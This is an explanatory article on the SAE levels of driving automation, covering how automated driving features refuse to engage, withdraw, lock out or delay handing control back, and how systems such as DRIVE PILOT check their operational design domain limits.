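# Levels of driving automation and the handover to the driver when a system declines to operate

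## The six levels and what each asks of the person in the driver's seat

Driving automation is the use of hardware and software to do part or all of the driving on a sustained basis. Cars from many makers can hold their lane and their distance from the car ahead while the driver watches. A few can drive for a while with nobody watching. Each system works only on certain roads, at certain speeds and in certain weather. Outside those conditions, a person has to drive or the car has to stop. Engineers, regulators and carmakers sort these systems into six levels, numbered 0 to 5. SAE International, an association of engineers in the aerospace, car and truck industries, first published the levels in 2014. Each level defines how the person and the machine divide the driving, including who has to act when the machine stops driving.

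A commuter's car might have a feature for motorway traffic jams. She presses the button on a street near her home, but the display shows that the feature is unavailable, so she keeps driving. On the motorway, traffic slows to a crawl and she presses the button again. This time the car takes over steering, using the pedals and monitoring the traffic, and she answers her messages. Twenty minutes later the jam clears, a chime sounds and an instruction to drive appears on the display. She looks up, takes the wheel and drives the rest of the way.

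Most of the technical names for the parts of that trip come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard known in the trade as J3016. The car took over the *driving task*, which is the moment-to-moment work of steering, controlling speed, watching the road and reacting. The roads, speeds, weather, light and other conditions for which the maker designed the feature form its *operational design domain*, or ODD. The street near her home lay outside the ODD, which explains the *refusal to engage*. While the feature ran, it was an *automated driving system* and the woman was its *fallback-ready user*, who could look away but had to respond when called. The chime was a *takeover request*, termed a "request to intervene" in the standard and a "transition demand" in United Nations vehicle rules. When she took the wheel, she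 performed the *fallback*, the response required when a system fails or leaves its ODD. Had the engine died instead, she would have steered onto the hard shoulder and stopped. A stable stop like that, which lowers the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue, is a *minimal risk condition*.

### What the definitions cover

SAE International lists six subtasks in what it calls the "dynamic driving task": steering; accelerating and braking; monitoring the surroundings, from detecting an object to preparing a response; carrying out that response; planning manoeuvres; and making the car conspicuous with lights, horn and signals. The task excludes strategic decisions about whether, when and where to travel and which route to take, so navigation software that picks the route does not automate any part of the task.

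A system also counts as driving automation only if it performs its part of the driving continuously, responding to events as they happen. Automatic emergency braking and electronic stability control act only for a moment, so a car with just those two systems is Level 0. A car with conventional cruise control is also Level 0, because the system holds a set speed regardless of traffic. Adaptive cruise control is Level 1 because it keeps a gap to the car ahead.

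An ODD can include road type, speed, weather, daylight, geography, traffic density and details such as lane markings. A feature has one ODD, however many variables it covers, and works as designed only when all of them are within bounds. In practice, the boundary can be blurred. In one J3016 example, a Level 3 motorway feature that needs visible lane lines reaches a short stretch where they have faded, and continues for a while by using a digital map and the car ahead. When the lines disappear again for longer, the system, not the person, determines that a takeover is needed and issues a request. SAE International adds in a footnote that an ODD may also reflect a maker's revenue hopes or its strategy for managing risk, so a refusal does not always mean that the car could not have handled the conditions.

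Driving and fallback are separate functions. A system can drive competently inside its ODD and still have no reliable way to respond when it must stop driving. Levels 3 and 4 differ in whether a person or the system performs the fallback. A person can either drive on, if the car is in working order, or bring it to a minimal risk condition. An automated system can only do the latter. Depending on what has failed and where the car is, that may mean stopping in the lane, moving to the shoulder or returning to the depot.

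### Five questions and six levels

Five questions fix the level of a feature:

1. Does the system handle either steering or speed on a sustained basis?
2. Does it handle both at once?
3. Does it also do the watching and reacting?
4. Does it also perform the fallback?
5. Does an ODD limit it?

If the answer to the first question is no, the feature is at Level 0. A feature that controls only steering or only speed is at Level 1, and one that controls both is at Level 2. A system that also does all the watching and reacting is at Level 3. One that can also perform the fallback whenever needed is at Level 4, or at Level 5 if no ODD limits it. The table adds a column not covered by the five questions, based on the roles that SAE International assigns to the person and the system at each level.

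| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and reacting | Fallback | Who decides when the system runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | No system to run |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 2, partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 3, conditional driving automation | System | System | Fallback-ready user | User chooses to engage, but only inside the ODD; user can end it at once |
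| 4, high driving automation | System | System | System | User or fleet dispatcher chooses to engage, but only inside the ODD; system may delay handing back |
| 5, full driving automation | System | System | System | User or fleet dispatcher, wherever a human could drive; system may delay handing back |

The entry "driver" for watching and reacting at Levels 1 and 2 is slightly simplified. Adaptive cruise control does detect the car ahead, but it cannot recognise or respond to some events, and the driver has to cover all of them. J3016 therefore groups Levels 1 and 2 as *driver-support features* and keeps the name "automated driving system" for Levels 3 to 5.

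Levels apply to individual features, and one car may have features at several levels, such as adaptive cruise control at Level 1, motorway assistance at Level 2, a traffic-jam feature at Level 3 and automated valet parking at Level 4. The car's level at any moment is that of whichever feature is running, which is how the commuter went from Level 0 to Level 3 and back in a single trip.

*Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE*, a guide to the levels from the Russian newspaper Kommersant, classifies systems from BMW, Ford and Tesla as Level 2. It lists Honda as the first maker to sell a Level 3 car, in 2021, followed by Mercedes-Benz in 2023. Its example of Level 4 is Waymo's driverless taxis, in service since 2020. No system had reached Level 5 by the start of 2026.

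### What changes at Level 3

At Levels 1 and 2 the driver supervises the feature. The driver has to watch both the road and the feature, correct the feature's mistakes, take over the whole driving task immediately when needed, and judge whether the feature should be on at all. A Level 2 feature has an operational design domain (ODD), but the definition of the level doesn't require the feature to detect the edge of that domain or switch itself off there. The feature may therefore run on a road its maker never intended it for, and the driver has to notice when it does.

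SAE International reverses this for Levels 3 and 4. Manufacturers design every such system to monitor its own ODD limits while it runs and to prevent engagement or operation beyond them. The reversal follows from the rest of the definition, because a person who is allowed to read throughout the journey cannot be relied on to notice thickening fog.

Under J3016, the fallback-ready user has to be receptive. J3016 distinguishes this from monitoring with the example of a fire alarm or a ringing telephone, which a person can become aware of without having listened for it. The user has to respond to a takeover request and, with or without a request, to a failure plain enough to feel, such as a burst tyre that drags the car to the left. She is not expected to notice if the glass drops out of a door mirror on a free-flowing motorway.

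Because of that second duty, a Level 3 car should give up the driving task when the user asks for it. She may have felt something that the system does not monitor, such as a broken suspension part, and a system that could keep control would obstruct the fallback it relies on. A Level 4 system may delay the handover, because the person in the driver's seat is a passenger and the system does not rely on her as a fallback. SAE International describes a car in a tight bend that releases the steering only gradually, as the person's own steering shows that she is fully back in the task. In another example, a car travelling in a fast convoy with gaps too small for a human driver leaves the convoy before it lets anyone drive. The maker of a Level 4 system may also bar people from performing the fallback if that reduces the risk of a crash.

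Starting at Level 3, the system can therefore decline to drive, and starting at Level 4, it can also temporarily decline to let a person drive.

An alert to take over can look the same at Level 3 and Level 4. When a Level 4 car nears the end of its ODD, such as the last motorway exit before a town, it may alert the person in the driver's seat that she should drive if she wants to complete her trip. Under J3016, this is not a request to intervene. If she sleeps through it, the car performs the fallback and stops by itself.

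### Some hard cases

Such strict categories produce awkward cases. SAE International settles most of them with a single rule that bases the level on the roles the manufacturer designed for the person and the system, regardless of what either actually does.

Suppose the commuter falls asleep while the traffic-jam feature is driving. The feature is still Level 3 and she is still the fallback-ready user, even though J3016 defines that user as someone who is able to drive and receptive to requests. This is consistent only if "fallback-ready user" refers to an expected role, just as someone who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver. An investigator can therefore use the level to determine who was supposed to take over, but not whether anyone in the car was capable of doing so. If she keeps sleeping after the request, the vehicle may brake to a stop in its lane.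 J3016 calls this a "failure mitigation strategy" and treats it as a vehicle function separate from the fallback.

Some Level 2 cars do something very similar, braking to a standstill when the driver no longer shows any sign of supervising. These cars are still Level 2 because the driver is responsible for watching the road throughout, though an onlooker might mistake the stop for a Level 4 car performing its own fallback. The stop also doesn't fit the definition of a fallback, because the driver triggers it rather than a system failure or an exit from the ODD. J3016 doesn't call it a "failure mitigation strategy" either, since it reserves that term for systems that need no supervision.

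The test driver in a prototype robotaxi watches the road and stands ready to intervene, as a Level 2 driver does. SAE International nevertheless calls it incorrect to classify the car as Level 2 for that reason, because the level follows the design intended for production, and the maker intends a Level 4 feature. This seems to me the case where an outsider learns least from the label about the person in the seat, because she is a passenger according to the table but the safety of the test depends on her attention.

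A Level 3 car may be able to pull over unaided wherever it finds a clear shoulder and need the user only where there is none. It is still Level 3, however rare the exceptions, because somebody has to stay ready for them. J3016 rules out "partial Level 4" and fractions such as 2.5 or 4.7. A driverless car that occasionally needs a remote person to perform the fallback is Level 3 for the same reason. If the remote person only gives advice, for instance that the object in the lane is an empty bag, the car is still doing all the driving and remains Level 4. I think this strictness serves the user well, because she has to be as ready in a car that can stop itself nineteen times out of twenty as in one that never can, and a label of 3.9 would suggest that she could be less ready.

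### Where the levels came from

The scheme originated in a 2013 report on the legal consequences of vehicle automation by T. M. Gasser and colleagues, published by Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt). The SAE task force largely adopted the report's levels for the first edition of J3016 in January 2014. According to the 2021 edition, the task force added a Level 5, changed the level names to suit, and supplied supporting terms such as the driving task and the minimal risk condition. *SAE Publishes New J3016 Information Report* (In Compliance) gives the first edition's title, which covered only "automated driving systems". That edition used the term "driving modes" where later ones use the ODD.

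SAE International (2016) kept the names, numbers and functional distinctions of the 2014 version and clarified the boundaries between Levels 0, 1 and 2. Another revision followed in 2018, and SAE published the April 2021 edition jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) lists a clearer distinction between Levels 3 and 4 and new terms for remote support as the main changes in that edition. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), a report for the standard's tenth anniversary, describes a broader shift over the decade from a common vocabulary for engineers towards an account of the human roles.

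The 2021 text has no published successor yet. ISO's catalogue entry for the technically equivalent international version, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), still shows the first edition as the published one. A page of the same title from DIN, the German standards institute, lists a project to replace it that began in August 2023.

### Whether the numbers mislead

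The six levels are numbered in order, and the car trade has treated them as a scale of progress. City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* lists "L2.9 smart driving" among the slogans that Chinese makers used at launch events. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) uses "Level 2+" throughout for advanced hands-free systems and also mentions "L2++". Under J3016, the driver of an "L2.9" car has to watch the road just as much as the driver of any other Level 2 car, though a buyer could easily take the label to mean that the car is nearly at Level 3.

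SAE International describes the levels as nominal, meaning that the numbers are names and don't rank systems by merit, sophistication or order of arrival. Driverless shuttles on enclosed airport tracks, for example, have operated at Level 4 for decades, yet they are technically far less demanding than a Level 3 system that has to cope with mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads. A level describes who does what but not how difficult the conditions are, so an accurate description of a feature must also include its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which it is designed to work.

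That reply seems right about merit and difficulty, but it is weaker as an account of how SAE built and promoted the scale. The questions that determine a level are cumulative, and SAE lists, among its changes to the German scheme, distinctions that allow "a step-wise progression through the levels". SAE International's *SAE Updates J3016 Automated Driving Graphic* (2019), which announced a chart for consumers, reports that the committee wanted to explain how the features at each level relate to consumers' increased safety and convenience. Linking the levels to safety in this way gives people some encouragement to believe that a higher number means a safer car.

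A second complaint is that the maker assigns the level to its own product. SAE International accepts this as unavoidable because the level describes a design intention, which the maker knows but no test or set of tests could conclusively establish. This reasoning has some merit, since a tester could not tell from a thousand miles of faultless driving whether the designers were counting on somebody to take over. But the buyer has only the maker's word, and J3016 imposes no requirements that could hold the maker to it. Makers also have a motive to aim low, because S&P Global points out that a Level 2+ system stays below the threshold at which liability passes to the manufacturer.

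### Hands, eyes and mind

An alternative set of labels describes what the person may stop doing. Kommersant lists them beside the SAE numbers: "hands on" for Level 1, "hands off" for Level 2, "eyes off" for Level 3, "mind off" for Level 4 and "steering wheel optional" for Level 5. As instructions to a driver, these are far easier to understand than "conditional driving automation".

Labels such as "hands-free" do not correspond to the levels, though. J3016 defines Level 2 by who watches the road and does not mention where the driver's hands are. Local law can also determine whether hands-free driving is allowed, regardless of the label. According to S&P Global, mainland China prohibits it at both Level 2+ and Level 3.

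"Eyes on" and "eyes off" work better, though "eyes on" has to allow for glances at the mirrors or the radio. The labels divide the levels between 2 and 3, where SAE also draws its main line. Heavy Duty Trucking, a trade magazine, noted that SAE's consumer chart used blue and green to separate the technologies that need human supervision from those that do not. But the labels don't distinguish Level 3 from Level 4. A fallback-ready user at Level 3 and a passenger at Level 4 may both take their eyes off the road, but only the passenger may go to sleep, and a driver who knows her car only as "eyes off" cannot tell which of the two she is.

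## The ways a system can decline to drive

The commuter's traffic-jam feature declined to drive twice on one trip. It refused to engage near her home, and it issued a takeover request when the jam cleared. The second was a *withdrawal*, in which a system that is already running stops driving or signals that it will. Only a withdrawal creates a handover, because after a refusal to engage the driver is still driving.

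Automated driving features in production cars decline to drive in six main ways. In the table, "driving" means being responsible for the driving task, so at Level 2 the person counts as driving even while the feature steers.

| Case | Who is driving when it happens | Warning | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal to engage | The person | None needed; the display may give a reason | Keep driving |
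| Planned withdrawal at a known boundary | The system at Level 3; the person at Level 2 | A notice ahead of the boundary, often with the distance left | Get ready, then take over |
| Unplanned withdrawal with a takeover request | The system at Level 3; the person at Level 2 | Seconds | Look up and take over |
| Withdrawal without useful warning | Usually the person, with the feature steering | A light or chime as the help stops, or nothing | Notice, and steer |
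| Lockout | The person, who has stopped paying attention | Repeated reminders beforehand | Resume driving, then do without the feature for a time |
| Refusal to hand control back at once | The system, or both briefly | The person starts it, so no surprise | Keep steering until the feature is off |

### Refusing to start

Mercedes-Benz's *S-Class DRIVE PILOT Supplement* (2024), part of the American owner's manual, describes a Level 3 feature for divided highways at up to 40 mph. White lamps on two steering-wheel buttons light up when the feature is available. If the driver presses a button while the lamps are dark, the display shows why the system did not activate.

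Many of the possible reasons concern the road or the weather, such as darkness, rain, cold, a tunnel, roadworks, missing lane markings or a pedestrian near the lane. DRIVE PILOT may also decline to drive for reasons that have little to do with either, such as low washer fluid, a roof rack, a phone with no connection or sunglasses too dark for the camera that monitors the driver's eyes. A driver therefore can't assume that the road ahead is dangerous just because the system declines to drive.

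A system sometimes declines to drive without giving the driver a reason. Super Cruise, the hands-free Level 2 feature that General Motors sells under several brands, has a button the driver can hold down to see why it is unavailable. Chevrolet warns that the message may be only "Super Cruise Unavailable", which can follow an error or a lost connection. In a bulletin to dealers, General Motors describes customers who got that message on roads where the feature should have worked, sometimes with no fault code stored in the car.

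When a system declines to turn on, the driver keeps steering and watching the road, as she was doing before she pressed the button. She goes without help she may have wanted, but she does not have to work out again what the traffic around her is doing.

A refusal is less clear-cut while the system is switching on. After the driver presses the button, DRIVE PILOT can take several seconds to establish its speed and distance. The steering-wheel lights pulse turquoise during this time, and the driver remains in charge until they glow steadily. If the conditions aren't met in time, the lights pulse red and a tone sounds. The General Motors bulletin describes a worse case, in which Super Cruise engages for a few seconds, signals that the driver isn't watching the road and then requires her to take control. Because the system has already engaged, this is a withdrawal rather than a refusal, and it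 can happen just after she has let go of the wheel.

### Withdrawing with notice

The end of an approved stretch of motorway is the simplest case, because it is marked on the car's map. DRIVE PILOT can first show a message while its lights stay turquoise. Nearer the boundary, the lights turn yellow and the display counts down the remaining distance. The fallback-ready user should use this time to look around and prepare to drive. If she does nothing, the lights eventually flash red and the takeover request begins.

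Mercedes-Benz lists an accident on the carriageway, an approaching ambulance and an intervention by the stability control among the events that can make DRIVE PILOT unavailable. In an unplanned withdrawal like these, the system skips the yellow stage and goes straight to the red lights and warning tone. The user then has at most ten seconds to respond, and at 40 mph the car covers about 180 metres in that time. If the user still does not react, the car brakes to a standstill with its hazard lights on.

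The response is the same in both cases, but after a yellow countdown the driver knows the red lights are coming and may already have put her laptop away. With an ambulance, she gets no advance warning, and the traffic she looks up at is probably unusual, since something unusual triggered the request.

A takeover request at Level 2 can look almost identical to one at Level 3. Buick's *How to use Super Cruise* describes a flashing red light bar and beeps when the feature can't operate properly in the current conditions. The car then coasts until the driver steers. If she ignores a further alert with a voice prompt, the car brakes gradually to a stop in its lane. Because she was supposed to be watching the road all along, in principle she only has to take back the steering and speed.

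A driver who takes over may still have some assistance. If a DRIVE PILOT user switches the feature off with the buttons, the car's Level 2 steering and distance assistance may start in its place, provided she had selected them beforehand. The car then still steers itself, but she must watch the road, which she can easily miss if she notices only that the wheel is moving.

### Withdrawing without useful warning

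A warning is useful only if the driver notices it in time to act. Level 2 features often fail to provide such a warning. Kia's *Lane Following Assist operation* lists only one signal for the loss of steering assistance, a small green indicator on the instrument panel that blinks and turns grey. Kia also describes an audible alarm, but only for drivers who have taken their hands off the wheel. A driver watching the road, as Kia instructs, could easily miss the indicator changing.

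One system's message can also hide another's warning. Hyundai's *Lane Keeping Assist Malfunction and Limitations* cautions that the feature's message may not appear if another system is showing one. Lane keeping assistance of this kind acts too briefly to count as driving automation, but the same problem could affect any feature that shares the display.

The American motoring organisation AAA (2020) found that during 4,000 miles of real-world driving, Level 2 features often disengaged with little notice, handing control back to the driver almost instantly. The definition of Level 2 allows this because it guarantees no time budget, which is the interval between a request to take over and the moment when the driver must be in control.

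A Level 3 feature is supposed to give that interval, but it can warn the driver only about problems it has detected. Mercedes-Benz acknowledges that in rare cases DRIVE PILOT may not react when another road user touches the car, and so may not issue a takeover request. This is strictly a failure to withdraw, and it may be the worst of these cases for the driver, who is allowed to look away and gets no warning to look back.

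### Lockout

A *lockout* is a refusal caused by the driver's own behaviour, such as repeated inattention. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a manual page for older Model S cars, describes one for a Level 2 feature. A message reminds the driver to apply slight force to the steering wheel. If she ignores it, the display flashes and then chimes. If she keeps ignoring such prompts, the feature shuts off for the rest of the drive. If she still does not steer, the car sounds a continuous chime, turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop.

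Tesla calls each such shutdown a "strikeout", and three of them suspend the feature for a week. Strikeouts are counted per car, so one driver's inattention can cause another to lose the feature. A strikeout lapses after three and a half days without a new one. Tesla North's *Tesla Lowers Autopilot and FSD Strike Forgiveness Window to 3.5 Days* (2025) reports that the period had been seven days, and that the limit is five strikes in cars with a cabin camera and three in cars without one.

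Other makers set a much shorter penalty. Super Cruise and DRIVE PILOT become unavailable after the driver fails to respond to an alert and the car stops, but the driver can restore them by switching the car off and on again.

A lockout that begins on the road has two stages. The system first withdraws, handing control to a driver whose inattention has just triggered the lockout. It then refuses every attempt to switch the feature on. These refusals are easy to defend as a deterrent, but the handover, considered alone, is harder to defend. The later discussion of driver monitoring covers how well the car can tell whether the driver is attentive.

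### Control that comes back late

In the remaining case, the person wants to drive and the system does not immediately hand over control. SAE International gives two hypothetical examples, a Level 4 car in a tight bend and one in a close-packed convoy. Robotaxi passengers may be able to demand a stop but cannot take over driving, so robotaxis are covered in the later discussion of stopping.

DRIVE PILOT has a mild form of the same behaviour. Pressing either button switches it off. Steering, braking or accelerating may also switch it off, or may instead trigger a takeover request, depending on how and how hard the driver intervenes. This makes some sense as protection against a knee bumping the wheel. But Mercedes-Benz returns responsibility for driving to the driver as soon as she steers, accelerates or brakes, so she can briefly be responsible for the car before her input is clear enough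 to switch the system off.

General Motors' *Information on Super Cruise Escalation Cancellation* (2022) is a guide for dealers whose customers have trouble cancelling Super Cruise's red alert. The alert ends only when the system detects that the driver has taken control, and a driver may think she has done so before the system detects it. She should keep holding the wheel and driving, whatever colour the light bar is.

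### Whether refusing is the safe choice

Makers usually present a refusal as caution, and the reasoning behind it has three premises:

1. The system is less reliable outside its ODD than inside it.
2. An attentive person is available to drive.
3. Outside the ODD, that person drives more safely alone than with the system running under her supervision.

If all three hold, the system should decline. The first premise is usually sound, though a maker may also draw an ODD narrowly for commercial reasons. Nissan, for example, advises Leaf drivers not to use Steering Assist, the car's lane-centring feature, in rain, fog or snow, because it may not detect the lane markers properly and the driver could lose control. But even a large drop in reliability does not show that the driver would be better off without the system.

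The six cases differ in how well the second premise holds, that a person is ready to drive. It is most secure when a system refuses to start, because somebody is already driving. When a Level 3 system withdraws, the person may not be ready for several seconds, because the design allowed them to look away. In a lockout, the reason for the refusal is evidence that the person is not ready.

The argument depends most on the third premise. A driver supervising an unreliable feature has to catch its mistakes as well as watch the traffic. AAA (2025) tested five cars with Level 2 features designed for traffic jams and recorded a notable event every 3.2 miles, or about every nine minutes. The most common were other vehicles cutting in and poor lane centring. If a feature needs that much attention in the traffic it was built for, it is reasonable to expect an alert driver to do better without it in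 conditions it was not built for. But AAA did not compare these drives with unassisted ones, so its figures make the premise plausible without establishing it.

Refusing to operate is safer when the risk of a crash is lower with the driver driving without the system than with her supervising it. Both risks depend on the road, the weather and the state of the driver, so an ODD limit based only on the road and the weather leaves out a relevant factor.

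In the 2025 Nissan Leaf, Steering Assist, which keeps the car centred in its lane, cancels once the wipers have run at high speed for more than about ten seconds. Two chimes sound, a message appears and the driver has to steer without it. A tired driver in heavy rain at night could therefore lose the system after relying on it for an hour.

The first premise holds here, because light reflecting off a wet road can hide the lane markers. The second holds only in the sense that somebody is in the driver's seat. It is uncertain whether the third holds. Without help, she may drift out of her lane, and a feature that found the lines most of the time might prevent some of those drifts. But it might also follow a shining seam in the tarmac towards the barrier, and she might be too drowsy to correct it. No measure of the rain, including the wiper setting, is enough to determine which danger is greater.

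A tired driver's best option is to stop and rest, but switching off the lane-centring does not make her do so. Mercedes-Benz tells DRIVE PILOT users to take regular breaks and says the feature is no substitute for a well-rested driver. This is good advice, but it relies on the tired driver's own judgement.

A system that declines to drive can still leave some assistance on. When DRIVE PILOT switches off, the car turns on its emergency braking, lane keeping and blind-spot assistance, even if the driver had disabled them. A Tesla driver whose use of the system is suspended keeps cruise control and the active safety features. This kind of design removes sustained steering, which drivers may come to rely on, but keeps the brief interventions that might correct a drift out of the lane. It would help a tired driver somewhat, but a camera that cannot find the lane markings for one feature is unlikely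 to find them for another.

The argument for declining is strong when the system refuses to start and an alert driver is already at the wheel. It is weaker when the system withdraws while the car is moving, because the handover adds its own risk. A prudent designer would therefore set stricter conditions for starting than for continuing through a brief lapse, provided the system can still drive safely until the person is ready.

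### Availability as a sign that the road is safe

A system that refuses to drive in bad conditions might mislead drivers at other times. If the feature is unavailable in storms and at roadworks, a driver may come to take the white lamp as assurance that the road ahead is safe, and relax or speed up.

A system's availability often doesn't mean that conditions are suitable for it. Nissan advises against using Steering Assist in any rain, but the car cancels it only when the wipers run at high speed, so the feature can remain available in a steady drizzle. Availability is better evidence of suitable conditions in a Level 3 car, which has to enforce its limits, but even there it shows only that the system hasn't detected a condition that would prevent it from operating.

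Direct evidence that drivers make this inference is hard to find. AAA warned after its 2020 tests that such systems may lull drivers, but this was a judgement about reliance on a running feature, not a measurement of what people conclude from an indicator lamp. A proper test would put drivers on the same wet road, with the lamp on for some and off for others, and compare their speeds and following distances. Until such results exist, the objection is a reasonable worry about display design but does not establish a drawback of refusing to operate.

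### The selection effect in crash comparisons

Refusals also bias simple comparisons of crash rates in the system's favor. When a system declines to drive difficult miles, people drive them instead, so the system's crash rate comes from easier miles.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that human drivers crash once per million miles in clear weather and three times per million miles in rain, and that 80% of all miles are clear. The human average is

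0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 crashes per million miles.

Now suppose a system runs only in clear weather and crashes 1.2 times per million miles. People crash once per million miles in clear weather, so the system's crash rate is 20% worse in the same conditions, even though it looks about 14% safer than the human average of 1.4 in all weather. If the system took over every clear mile and people drove the wet ones, the overall crash rate would rise from 1.4 to 1.56.

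Comparing the same cars with the system on and off holds the vehicle and perhaps the owner constant, but in this example it makes the error larger. If the system drives all the clear miles, every mile with the system off is wet, and the comparison becomes 1.2 against 3. The system appears to cut crashes by 60% even though it has made the roads more dangerous.

The remedy is to compare the system with people driving in the conditions where it runs, which here means comparing 1.2 with 1. Reweighting the data cannot show how the system would perform in rain, because it has driven no miles in rain. For a feature like DRIVE PILOT, the comparison would also have to leave out human driving in darkness, cold, tunnels and roadworks, and at speeds above 40 mph, because the feature's limits exclude those conditions too.

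Limiting a system to certain conditions can make it look less safe as well as safer. A traffic-jam feature operates among closely packed cars, where minor bumps are presumably common and deaths rare. Even if it drove just as safely as a person in the same jam, it could have a higher overall crash rate than the average driver and a much lower death rate.

Published crash-rate comparisons vary in how they account for driving conditions. For years Tesla compared the crash rate of cars using Autopilot, its driver-assistance package, with an average for all driving in the United States. Drivers use Autopilot mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads, so the comparison favours Autopilot. Researchers at Waymo, the robotaxi company, have instead drawn their human benchmarks from the cities and types of road where its taxis operate. This is a much fairer comparison, although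 matching the roads doesn't by itself account for differences in weather or time of day.

The two AAA studies are also a poor basis for judging whether the systems got worse. AAA recorded an issue every 8 miles in 2020 and a notable event every 3.2 miles in 2025, but the later tests took place in heavy traffic, where other cars constantly cut in, and the two studies may not have counted the same things. The 2025 study's comparison of hands-on and hands-off features in heavy traffic is fairer because both kinds faced similar conditions.

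## How a system judges that conditions are beyond its limits

From the moment the driver turns it on, the system has to keep comparing the street, the weather, the traffic and the car's equipment with the limits the maker set. For each limit, the maker has to choose something the car can measure, a threshold, and a delay before the system reacts. A poor choice can cause a *false refusal*, in which the system declines to drive in conditions it could have handled, or a *false permission*, in which it drives in conditions it can't handle.

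### Writing a limit that a car can check

A phrase such as "good weather" is too vague to test. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), a British specification also called PAS 1883, divides the ODD into attributes, many of them with units. The attributes fall into three groups: scenery, such as road type and tunnels; environmental conditions, such as weather, light and radio connections; and dynamic elements, meaning the traffic and the car's own speed. In the suggested bands, rain below 2.5 millimetres an hour is light and rain above 7.6 is heavy. Daytime means more than 2,000 lux of ambient light, and night means less than 1 lux.

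One worked example in the specification covers a trial at the Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London. The vehicles could run by day or night, in rain of up to 10 millimetres an hour and winds of up to 15 metres a second. They could also run in light or moderate snow, but not on roads with ice or potholes.

Limits can depend on one another. A maker might allow 70 mph on a dry road but only 40 mph in rain, and that rule doesn't fit in a checklist with one row per condition. Khastgir therefore also shows how to write an operational design domain (ODD) as sentences with exceptions.

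Khastgir requires anyone setting a rain limit to state the period and area that the figure covers, because rainfall varies within seconds and over tens of metres. A car can be in a downpour while the average rainfall for the past minute is still within the limit.

PAS 1883 requires a system to monitor these attributes while it drives, but does not cover how. ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), the international standard on the subject, has the same gap. BSI, the British standards body, withdrew Khastgir's version of PAS 1883 in March 2025, and its replacement, *Operational design domain* (2025), is a guide to applying the ISO standard. Two makers can therefore set the same rain limit but check it with different sensors, so that their systems refuse to operate at different moments on the same road.

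### What DRIVE PILOT checks

Mercedes-Benz has withdrawn DRIVE PILOT from sale, but its documents still describe fairly fully how this Level 3 feature checks its limits. According to *Introducing DRIVE PILOT* (2023), most of which dates from before the launch, the feature runs only on approved stretches of motorway, which are stored in a detailed digital map.

The car must locate itself precisely to tell whether it is on the motorway, since a slip road may run only a few metres away. DRIVE PILOT uses two independent methods. It uses satellite positioning with live corrections, and it compares the signs, poles and guardrails its sensors detect with those stored in the map.

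A map made in advance can't show today's fog or an icy road. To detect these temporary conditions, Mercedes-Benz combines dedicated sensors, such as one for road moisture, with continuous checks on how well the car's other sensors are working. A moisture sensor can detect a wet road before the camera has any trouble, but it can't detect smoke. A check on the camera's performance can respond to anything that degrades the image, including smoke, insects and causes that engineers didn't anticipate, but only once the image has begun to deteriorate.

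The table lists signals that a car can use for the main kinds of limit. Not every car has all of them.

| Condition | What the car can measure | How the measurement can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Road and location | Satellite position and landmarks, compared with a map | The road has changed since the last map update |
| Lane markings | Camera image, with the map as a short-term substitute | A seam in the tarmac can resemble a line |
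| Rain and wet road | Rain sensor, moisture sensor, wiper speed | Spray from a lorry can resemble rain |
| Light | Light sensor, time of day | Low sun gives plenty of light but can blind a camera |
| Blocked or dirty sensor | Loss of contrast or echoes, disagreement between sensors | An empty landscape also returns few echoes |
| Grip | Wheel slip, stability control, outside temperature | Slip shows up only once a tyre has started to slide |
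| Traffic | Radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light), camera, live traffic reports | A large vehicle ahead can hide the rest of the queue |

Grip is especially hard to measure because a car usually has to use some of it to find out how much there is. DRIVE PILOT's temperature limit is presumably a proxy for the risk of ice, which would explain why the feature can be unavailable on a cold but dry road.

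In the version covered by the European manual, which works at speeds of up to 60 km/h, Mercedes-Benz requires a suitable vehicle in front, neither too far away nor too wide. This traffic limit puts an empty motorway on a fine day outside the ODD, although most drivers would consider it the easiest road to drive.

The American manual describes a fault message for the radar and lidar, "Temporarily Unavailable Sensors Dirty". Besides dirt, damage and heavy rain or snow, Mercedes-Benz lists a long country drive without other traffic, "e.g. in the desert", as a possible cause. This is probably because a blocked radar produces much the same signal as a working one with nothing to detect. If the system registers a lack of echoes as a fault, it will sometimes decline to operate when the radar is working, and it will display the wrong reason to the driver.

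Published conditions indicate a system's limits only roughly. The California DMV, the state's vehicle licensing department, permits DRIVE PILOT only on highways in daylight at up to 40 mph, and excludes heavy rain, heavy fog, flooded roads and construction zones. The American manual lists "precipitation" without the word "heavy", and Mercedes-Benz's *DRIVE PILOT*, a page for buyers, lists "clear weather" as a requirement. None of these gives a rainfall rate, so a driver in light drizzle has to press the button to find out whether the feature is available.

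The California permit also excludes any weather "determined to impact performance of DRIVE PILOT". This is a sensible catch-all, but it defines the limit by the system's performance, so it offers no protection if the system fails to detect that its performance has dropped.

### Thresholds and delays

If a maker set a single limit of 2.5 millimetres of rain an hour and the rainfall varied between 2.3 and 2.7, the feature would switch between available and unavailable every few seconds. At Level 3, the driver would have to take over each time it became unavailable.

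The usual remedy is to set two thresholds, an arrangement called *hysteresis*. The feature might withdraw when the rain exceeds 2.5 millimetres an hour, but become available again only when the rate has stayed below 1.5 for two minutes. The feature then withdraws only once during the shower, and the driver goes without it until the rain has clearly eased.

A maker can also delay the withdrawal. Mercedes-Benz's DRIVE PILOT relies on the map during a short loss of lane markings and issues a takeover request only if the loss is prolonged. Similarly, Nissan requires ten seconds of fast wiping, as described earlier, so that a splash from a puddle does not cancel the steering assistance.

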